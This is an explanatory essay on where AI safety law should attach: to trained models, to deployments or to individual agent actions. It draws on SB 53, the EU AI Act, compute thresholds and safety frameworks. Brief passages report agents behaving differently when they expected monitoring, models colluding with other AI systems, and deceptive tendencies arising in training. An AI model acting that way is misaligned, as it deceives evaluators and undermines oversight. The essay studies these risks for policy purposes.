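# Should AI safety obligations attach to models, deployments or individual agent actions?

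## What a safety obligation can attach to

An AI safety obligation is a duty to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. A law may impose it, or a company may adopt it as its own policy. Examples include publishing test results before releasing a product and having a person approve a payment before software makes it. Lawmakers have attached such duties to the trained model at the core of an AI product, to an organisation's use of the product, and more recently to individual decisions that software makes or helps to make. Some scholars would rather attach them to the company that builds the models. The choice determines who has to do the work and which failures nobody has a duty to prevent.

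### One assistant and its layers

An invented example shows how the terms differ. A software firm sells an office assistant to small businesses. Rather than train its own AI model, the firm pays a large AI developer for access to a general-purpose one, which can handle a wide range of tasks. A retailer with a dozen employees buys the assistant and connects it to the shop's email, customer database and accounts. The owner then asks the assistant to remind everyone whose March invoice is still unpaid.

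The trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). On its own, the file does nothing. It cannot send an email, and it holds no information about the retailer. The software firm adds standing instructions, a window to type in, code that carries text to the model and back, and connections to other programs. The model and these additions together make up the AI system. Many other firms may have built quite different systems on the same model.

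A deployment is the system at work in a particular place, for a particular purpose, with particular data and permissions. The retailer has one deployment, and a dentist who runs the same assistant has another, with patient files instead of sales records. Safety engineers have assessed safety by deployment for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, the people at risk are frail residents who may move unpredictably, so the robot's builders need to limit the force of its touch. The factory robot mostly endangers maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near.

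Under EU law, the software firm is the provider of the system, the party that supplies it. The retailer is the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority. The developer that trained the model is the provider of the model.

The assistant is also an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses that word for systems that pursue complex goals by taking actions on their own, with little human oversight. The owner did not say how to find the unpaid invoices or what to write, so the assistant works that out as it goes. It queries the accounts and gets back eleven names, looks up their addresses in the customer database, drafts the reminders and sends them.

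That ordered series of steps is the path, which *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) writes as P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), recording each step's type, input and output. A step may be a call to the language model, whose output can vary between runs. It may also be a call to an outside tool in a fixed format, or a hand-off to another agent, which then produces its own path. Because the model chooses each step based on earlier ones, the same request could produce a different path next Monday. For example, the assistant might or might not check for payments that arrived over the weekend.

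A tool call is different from an action, though people often confuse the two. A tool call is a request in the form of a short piece of structured text, here asking the email program to send this message to that address. An action is the step that changes something outside the assistant, in this case the email leaving the shop. If the email program is down, or the software firm's code blocks the request, the assistant has made a tool call but no action has occurred. Looking up an address is also a step on the path, though it changes nothing outside the assistant.

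A permission is a standing right to use a tool or access data. The retailer might let the assistant send email freely but require it to ask before issuing a refund. Permissions belong to the deployment, so the retailer can widen them without any change to the model.

On this Monday all eleven reminders are correct, and three customers pay by lunch.

### Trigger, duty-holder, content and time of check

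The drafter of a safety obligation must settle four things. The trigger is the fact that brings the duty into force. The duty-holder is the person or company that must meet it. The content is what they must do. The timing is when compliance is checked, which can be before release, when the system acts, or after harm has occurred.

Legislatures have attached safety obligations to different things. SB 53 attaches them to models. The EU's AI Act attaches them mainly to deployments, because most of its requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what it is for. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

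California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is an example of an obligation that attaches to a single act. It would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The governor has since signed it, Hale reported on October 1 in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). While the bill was pending, Allwork.Space reported that its provisions would take effect on July 1, 2027.

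| | SB 53 (model) | EU high-risk rules (deployment) | SB 947 (single act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations | An intended use on the Act's list, such as deciding access to education | A decision to fire or discipline a worker with the help of an automated system |
| Duty-holder | The model's developer | Mainly the system's provider | The employer |
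| Content | Publish a report on each new model, with its intended uses and any general restrictions | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Have a person oversee and verify the decision |
| Time of check | Before release or together with it | Before the system goes on the market, then throughout its life | Before the decision takes effect |

In ordinary use, the office assistant meets at most one of these triggers. If its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the developer must publish a report on it under SB 53. The software firm and the retailer have no duties under that law. Reminding customers about invoices is not on the EU's list, and nobody is losing a job. The only possible duty therefore falls on the developer, which the retailer may never have dealt with.

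A single law can fit more than one column. SB 947 is mostly about decisions, but according to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill, it also bans certain kinds of system, including those that infer sensitive information about workers. That ban attaches to the tool, regardless of what anyone decides with it.

SB 53 attaches obligations to an even wider mix of things. Its threshold is the computing power used to train a model, but once a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue has trained a model above that threshold, its duties extend across the company. It must publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework, and how it manages catastrophic risks from its own in-house use of its models. It must send summaries of its assessments of those in-house risks to the state's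 Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must also report when it releases a model and within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) described this kind of design in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, two months before SB 53 became law. The trigger is based on the model, but the duties cover the developer's risky activities as a whole. They thought this could be a sensible intermediate step towards a trigger based on the company itself. Gardhouse and colleagues think SB 53 goes a little further, by moving the trigger from the technical artifact to the developer. That seems only partly right, because although the revenue test applies to the company, a company of any size stays outside the law until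 it starts training a model above the threshold.

The reverse mixture is also possible. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law might cover developers based on their spending and require them to keep an up-to-date public document on how each of their public models should behave. The trigger is then the company, while the content concerns models. A legislature could also make a hospital's use of an agent the trigger and require a doctor's approval for each prescription the agent writes. "Model-based" or "use-based" therefore describes any law incompletely, and two people who disagree about the right unit may be talking about different rows of the table.

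The meaning of "deploy" also varies. In SB 53, to deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, which is closer to what most people would call a release. The statute has no term for the retailer's deployment, with its customer database and permissions.

The timing of a check limits what a duty can achieve. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a check can stop an action only if it runs before the action does. Reading the logs afterwards can only reveal a violation and raise an alarm. They add that a company may have only the logs if it does not control the environment its agent runs in. The retailer could easily be in that position, because it bought the assistant as a finished service. If so, it could not comply with a law that required it to prevent bad actions.

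### From "models or uses" to agents

Between 2023 and 2025 the argument was mostly about two of these candidates, models and their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing in July 2025, call the choice between regulating one or the other a key debate in policy on advanced AI. People who wanted to regulate uses said that doing so left developers free to experiment, while people who wanted to regulate models said that their approach put the burden on a few developers and left everyone else free to use the technology as they liked.

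American legislators have proposed attaching obligations to models and to deployments. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models submit plans to test for and prevent mass-casualty harms. Texas's HB 1709, which was pending until March 2025, would have made developers, distributors and business users write impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to things like jobs, loans or health care. The model-based approach has had more success since. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

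Both camps could usually assume that a person would read a model's answer and decide what to do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for agents, and they open with a low-stakes case. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that staff wanted and adjusted its stock to their tastes. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month at a loss.

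Anthropic tried again some months later with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved a good deal. When the same system then ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it ordered live fish, gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000.

The vending machine case is weak evidence about catastrophe, and Gardhouse and colleagues grant that the losses were trivial. It is better evidence about where to attach a duty. Both offices used the same system, so the difference between them came from the setting and the people who bargained with it. A duty to test the model before release would have had trouble distinguishing the two deployments, and a classification by use would have listed both as running a vending machine. The money was lost through separate actions, such as giving a discount or a free console, and somebody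 could in principle have stopped any one of them.

The third candidate is the individual action. If software acts without a person in between, a rule can attach to what it is about to do. Kaptein and colleagues argue for a more demanding version, a check on each proposed step that takes account of all the steps before it. Their case is conceptual, with no experiments yet to support it.

### Where the disagreements lie

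Where a safety obligation should attach depends largely on how much of the danger is set during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan hold that some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise during training, and that a model's users would have little ability to detect them. On that view, the obligation should not fall on a retailer that uses the model. Gardhouse and colleagues emphasize instead that what an agent does, and so the risk it poses, depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions. Both claims can be true, but of different failures. It is unclear which failures make up most of the danger, and the answer may change as models improve.

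Any law that sorts systems into classes in advance also has a timing problem. The class depends on what the provider says the assistant is for, while the retailer's permissions determine what it can access. If an assistant classed as low-risk can move money or delete records, its class is a poor guide to the worst thing it might do. Attaching the duty to individual actions avoids this problem, but only if a bad action can be recognised at the time. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that it always can be, since two steps that are harmless on their own can together cause a leak.

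The companies that might be held responsible each know only part of the system. The developer has never seen the shop, the retailer cannot inspect the model, and the software firm between them knows a little about both. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps in legal liability for agents remain, especially for model developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would make large developers the main target of regulation at the frontier, because companies change more slowly than models and are easier for a regulator to track. They concede that this could miss dangerous systems from smaller firms if powerful capabilities spread, and that they have no very good answer for that case.

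## The case for the trained model

People who want to regulate the trained model mostly worry about a few kinds of very large harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out the case a year before the EU's AI Act became law. It used the term "frontier models" for highly capable general models that might be able to help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, or escape human control by deceiving people. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the 24 contributors, so some of the push for stricter rules on the biggest developers came from their own employees.

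### The argument, premise by premise

Developers train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. In the process, the model acquires thousands of abilities that nobody programmed into it, including the ability to break into computers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that developers can forecast roughly how well a larger model will predict text, but that models occasionally turn out to have abilities nobody forecast. A developer may therefore build something dangerous without knowing it. If a dangerous ability is in the weights when training ends, every product that uses the model starts out with it. The case for attaching obligations to the trained model requires only that some of the total danger arises this way, and experiments would have to establish how much.

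The second premise is that very few organisations can do this kind of training. In 2024 a training run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. Such a run also needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and Caputo points out that a government can track both. If only a few rich companies are regulated, everyone else avoids the paperwork.

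Fixing a fault once in the model also takes less work than fixing it in every product. If 500 firms build products on a model that sometimes repeats private data from its training text, the developer can change the model, or each firm can write its own filter, and some of those filters will be bad. Gardhouse and colleagues think changing the model is the more reliable remedy for this fault and for prohibited content. They don't extend the point to risks that depend on an agent's tools and surroundings. The argument holds for faults that are the same in every deployment, but changing the model would have done little to stop the vending machine from giving away a PlayStation.

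Users cannot see inside the model. The retailer with the office assistant, for example, cannot check whether the underlying model knows how to attack a power grid. EU law partly accounts for this by requiring developers to give the firms that build on their models documentation about what the models can and cannot do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that those firms need the documentation to meet their own duties. But documentation can only cover what the developer knows, and the developer's knowledge is also incomplete. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which AI agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently when they did not, which makes any test before release less reliable.

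The last premise is that the law has to apply before a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can correct or withdraw it. Once the weights are published, copies sit on computers the developer doesn't control, and anyone with some skill can train the safeguards away. Anderljung and colleagues thought copies could spread quickly. A duty on deployers will not stop someone who has downloaded a model to build a weapon in private. The EU exempts many open-source developers from some paperwork, but the exemption doesn't cover models in the Act's top tier, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

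That last premise seems to me the hardest for a deployment-based approach to answer.

 The claim that only a few organisations can build such models looks the weakest, because training keeps getting cheaper.

The argument has many current supporters. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November 2026 three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders a letter urging them to fully enforce the Act's rules on frontier models. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They cited dangerous cyberattack abilities in the latest models, especially Anthropic's Mythos. Even some critics of the present rules accept the basic idea. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants special duties for the few models that could cause mass casualties or billion-dollar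 damage, and objects mainly to how legislators have identified them.

### Compute thresholds

A law for frontier models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they exist. Legislators have mostly relied on a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which special rules apply. The count combines the size of the model with the amount of training data, and a developer can estimate it in advance. For many large language models it is roughly

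C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. The six comes from the work done on each token. The computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is close to the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download in July 2024.

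A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed, the same training run would take about six weeks. The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is within 30% of the true figure. Even if the true figure were 30% below the estimate, the example model would still have used about 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

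This puts it well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 that American legislators have favoured. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the American figure in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Measure | Line, in training operations | Effect of crossing it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
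| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as a guide | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 | A presumption that the heavier duties apply | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | No longer in force |
| California's SB 1047, final text | 10^26, plus a training cost above $100 million | A safety plan and limits on release | Never became law |

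SB 1047 shows how much can depend on the definition. The version that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have kept powerful models covered as training became more efficient. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that test and required models to meet the $100 million cost condition as well as the compute threshold. As computing became cheaper, more large models would have fallen outside the law, and *Legal Considerations* notes that only a new statute could have changed the cost figure.

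Besides the safety plans, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which is the main argument for regulating deployments. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since kept the 10^26 threshold.

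### What happens above the EU line

EU law treats a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as probably matching or exceeding the abilities of the most advanced models, and calls it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. This can mean giving notice before training starts, because a developer that has reserved its chips can calculate how many operations training will take.

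The developer may argue that its model is an exception, for instance because benchmark results show that it is far behind the most advanced models. It has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission reviews the argument. Promising good safeguards doesn't exempt the model. The Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and that the safeguards are part of how the developer must manage it. This makes sense if the worry is that somebody might steal or publish the weights.

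The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as a systemic risk, and it says in its guidance on agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The American laws, however, don't cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and intrusion. These duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. The Commission treats the developer's later changes as part of the same model.

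Other companies rarely inherit the duties. The European Commission generally regards a firm that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for the example model would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The software firm behind the office assistant could adjust the model for years without coming close to that threshold.

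Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the four duties only in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of systemic-risk models and not to AI systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was already doing.

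Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the process works. The developer looks for systemic risks that its model could create, given its abilities and the ways people are likely to use it. Whatever that search turns up, the developer must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The developer then tests the model. Asking a model questions one at a time reveals little about how it would behave as an agent, so the developer must also connect it to tools and other software and see what it does over a series of steps. The tests have to be open-ended enough to find abilities nobody was looking for. The developer must also consider whether the model might collude with other AI systems.

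A duty on the model can therefore cover a good deal of agent behaviour. But the developer's tests depend on a guess about what other people will build. The developer might test the model with an email account and a fake customer database, but never try the combination of permissions that a particular retailer will choose.

The developer uses the results to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It defines risk tiers by what the model can do, and leaves a safety margin because tests miss things and because people may later find ways to make the model more capable. If the risk is too high, or soon will be, the developer must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Independent evaluators take part, but the developer makes the decision. The November 2026 open letter criticized this arrangement, saying that the most demanding duties rest on what developers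 declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

Sources disagree about the legal value of signing the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following it creates a presumption that the developer has complied with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, states that only formal European standards can create this presumption, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Parliament's reading fits better with the Commission's description of the Code as one way for developers to demonstrate compliance.

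### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers set out how they will make these decisions in a frontier safety framework. These frameworks began as company policy. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and decides in advance what safeguards a model with that ability would need. It then tests new models, and if one has the ability, the safeguards must be ready before release. OpenAI's April 2025 version had two levels. "High" models needed safeguards before release, and "Critical" models also needed them during development. Google DeepMind called its thresholds critical capability levels.

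Tests do not always show whether a model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. If a framework requires safeguards only after a test has proved the danger, a dangerous model can be released without them because the test was too weak to detect it.

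The Code turns this voluntary practice into a commitment for its signatories, who must create a framework, implement it and keep it up to date (reproduced in *AI Act Documents*). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), from the point of view of an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the Code and partly on policies that companies already had, and covers identifying risks, analysing them and then deciding whether to accept them.

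A framework must also specify who inside the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Developers must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. As with SB 53, the model triggers the obligations, but compliance depends on how the company runs itself.

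### Why the threshold decays

The most common objection is that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to danger. *Legal Considerations* describes it as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually exempts more capable models.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small, cheap model that worked through problems step by step before answering, was an early sign of the problem. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that it scored 70% on a difficult American school mathematics contest, while o1-preview, a larger model of the same kind, scored about 45%. The larger of two models is therefore not always the more capable one, even at a task both were built for. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of either model, so we can't tell from this comparison which side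 of a legal compute threshold they fell on.

Reasoning models also tend to do better when they have longer to think. That computation happens each time somebody uses the model, and a training threshold doesn't count it. Caputo suspected in early 2025 that the gains from larger initial training runs were running out, which other researchers disputed. The objection doesn't depend on who was right, because thinking time has become a second source of capability.

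Variable thinking time is a problem for the model-based case itself as well as for its thresholds. If one customer pays for an hour of thinking and another for a minute, they may get quite different capabilities from the same weights. Part of the capability then depends on the deployment. A developer can test its model with a lot of thinking time, but it can't know how much a customer will be able to afford in two years.

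Even the count of training operations is open to argument, because much training data is now synthetic, meaning that another model generated it. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model trains a smaller one, with 30 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. The large model generated 10 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth.

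Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing the synthetic data took another 8 × 10^24 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines all of that counts, including the text the developer threw away. The total is 9.8 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the large model do not count, although much of the small model's ability may come from it. If the developer had put all the synthetic text online, the 8 × 10^24 would not count either, because the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, even though the small model would be identical.

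If a developer starts from an older model's weights, the operations used to produce those weights count toward the new model's training compute, but operations used in failed experiments that only taught the staff something do not. The guidelines do not cover a run that crashes and resumes from a saved copy. Presumably the operations between the last save and the crash are excluded, because they contributed nothing to the final model. The guidelines also do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what the Act means.

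The threshold can also cover too many models. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will be ordinary by the standards of their time. The number of developers should grow more slowly than the number of models, since one company may train several, but the rules would no longer apply only to a handful of exceptional systems.

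### Whether the threshold can be repaired

Anderljung and colleagues proposed compute as an initial way to find models worth examining, not as a good measure of danger, and expected regulators to refine the scope later. The EU's rules come close to this, because a developer can contest its classification and the Commission can designate smaller models. The American threshold has no such flexibility. Caputo doubts that the EU's flexibility will matter much, because an AI Office with few staff will tend to rely on the one clear number it has. That seems plausible, especially for small models from companies the office has never heard of.

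The Commission can amend the EU threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026, with tens of models about to cross the threshold, the Commission still had not committed itself.

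The EU threshold still appears to be 10^25 in December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the July 2026 amendments to the Act, lists 11 changes, none of them to the threshold. Raising it would address the complaint that the law covers too many models, but would leave even more small, capable models outside the law.

Maldonado would rather define frontier models by what they can do. Under this proposal, Congress would tell the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly. This approach fits the law's purpose better, but it is harder to apply because developers can't test a model before it exists. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but it may not learn that a model is dangerous until the weights are already on its servers.

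Lawmakers must also choose between a fixed standard and a moving one. The EU compares each model with the most advanced models of the day, and the European Commission says that this level will change over time. That keeps the category small, but a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2029, when it may be too far behind the frontier to be covered. SB 1047's abandoned test compared models with 2024 performance. It would have kept covering dangerous models as they aged, but within a few years it might have covered a large part of the industry.

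A moving standard is reasonable if society's defences improve along with the models, as they may against cyberattacks. It is much harder to justify for biological weapons, because a vaccine or treatment can take years to develop. The fixed standard seems safer for these weapons, even though falling training costs would bring more and more developers under it, including small ones that a regulator would struggle to find.

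## The case for the deployment

Those who would attach safety obligations to deployments believe that if harm comes from how people use AI, a law can define dangerous models well and still miss most of what goes wrong. The best-known statement of this view is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that, with a few exceptions, one cannot meaningfully ask whether an AI model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it.

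### The email and the attachment

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or file. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open the attached document, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model, so a developer could reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

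Someone trying to make a biological weapon would also need help obtaining materials and keeping cells alive, and most of their questions would be ordinary ones in synthetic biology. Similarly, a propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones, so even a model that never stated a falsehood could help a propaganda campaign.

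Making the model refuse more often prevents some misuse but also turns away honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attackers use the output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing regardless of who or what wrote the message.

They would keep testing models, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also want outsiders to lead the tests. A developer that built the best possible hacking tool from its own model might have to admit it was selling something it could not make safe, so it has a reason not to try. This incentive is a problem for the EU's Code of Practice, under which the developer runs the assessment and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

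The essay is mostly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads. It accepts that studying the model makes sense when the worry is bad legal or medical advice. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. The essay originally included sexual images of adults made without consent in this group, but dropped the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person consented. A developer may still reasonably block all nude images, because users lose much less than they would if it blocked all emails.

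Agents weaken the argument somewhat. In 2024 a chatbot usually received one request and little other context. An agent asked to build a fake login page, write the message and send it to 300 people is given most of the scheme, and its developer could train it to refuse. A careful criminal can still split the work between several accounts, so the argument applies more to skilled attackers than to lazy ones.

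Even if defences belong outside the model, it does not follow that the law should put duties on deployers. In the phishing case the deployer is the criminal, who will not carry out a risk assessment. The email scanner belongs to the victim's email company, which may have nothing to do with the model. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that responsibility for misuse becomes very messy on their account. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor it for misuse and report what they find, but concede that this would not be enough.

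The argument for attaching obligations to deployments is stronger when the deployer is honest. A retailer that uses an AI office assistant knows what is in its customer database and what it wants the assistant to do, while the model's developer knows neither. If the assistant sends a customer's address to the wrong person, the retailer was in a better position than the developer to prevent it.

### The argument from innovation

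Business groups and investors often reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have usually regulated what people do with a technology rather than its makers. If somebody attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker rather than regulating how hammers are made. American lawmakers likewise set no special rules for the protocols that carry web pages and email, but anyone who used them to break the law was still liable.

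Perault's main concern is competition. Start-ups can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law about model training, as large companies can, so such laws would protect the companies that are already ahead. He adds that these laws do little for consumers, because fraud is illegal with or without AI. He would rather give prosecutors technical training and the resources to enforce existing law. Perault wrote for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on developers.

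The point about start-ups has less force against the laws on AI models that legislators have passed. Hardly any start-up meets SB 53's conditions on both computing power and revenue. The hammer is also an example that suits the argument. Governments regulate how companies make cars and medicines, partly because buyers cannot inspect them for hidden faults, and the retailer cannot inspect its model for hidden faults either.

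Perault also relies heavily on punishing harm after it happens. That can deter a company that expects to be sued, but it does little to stop someone who wants to start an epidemic. Most supporters of deployment-based rules want duties that apply earlier. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the United States should work through its existing agencies, which have experts in particular industries. An aviation regulator presumably knows more about how an autopilot can fail than a new AI agency would.

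Another Tech Policy Press article points out that a small model in a sensitive setting can do at least as much harm as a large general-purpose one. A hospital might use a small model to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Training it could take a tiny fraction of the computing power that triggers SB 53, but a mistake could still kill a patient. A law about deployments can cover the hospital without any estimate of how capable the model is.

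### How the EU sorts systems by use

The EU's AI Act is the largest attempt to attach safety obligations to deployments. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine practices it bans outright, including social scoring and, since December 2, 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems come next, then systems that only have to meet transparency rules. Everything else, probably including the office assistant's invoice reminders, has no specific duties.

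A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent safety check under EU law. The European Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Otherwise, its intended purpose must be on a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
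- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Only certain uses within each of these areas count as high-risk. Software that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes software that scores a company from its balance sheet, even if the lender also checks the finances of an owner who is backing the loan.

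The provider defines the system's intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents taken together. It classifies its own system before putting it on the market, and national authorities can check the classification. The system can be classified before anyone uses it for the listed purpose.

A provider may exempt even a system with a listed purpose if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Meeting one of these conditions is enough, so the provider does not have to show separately that the system is safe. The exemption is not available if the system profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability.

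The Commission's examples from hiring show how fine the distinctions can be.

| What the system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Helps a job-seeker adapt a CV to a vacancy | Outside the list, because the employer does not control it |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
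| Writes the same description but decides for itself what qualifications the job needs | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants, with a recruiter free to overrule it | High-risk |

The third and fourth systems might run on the same model and produce nearly identical text, but the fourth influences access to the job, which the employment rules are meant to protect. A classification based on the model could not separate them.

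### The duties and when they begin

Suppose a public hospital buys software to rank 400 applicants for 12 nursing posts. The software's provider must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If the provider discovers, for instance, that the software marks down people who took time off to raise children, it must correct this. The provider must also make the software appropriately accurate and tell the hospital how accurate it is. It must design the software so that a recruiter can understand the ranking, notice when it looks wrong, and overrule it or switch the software off.

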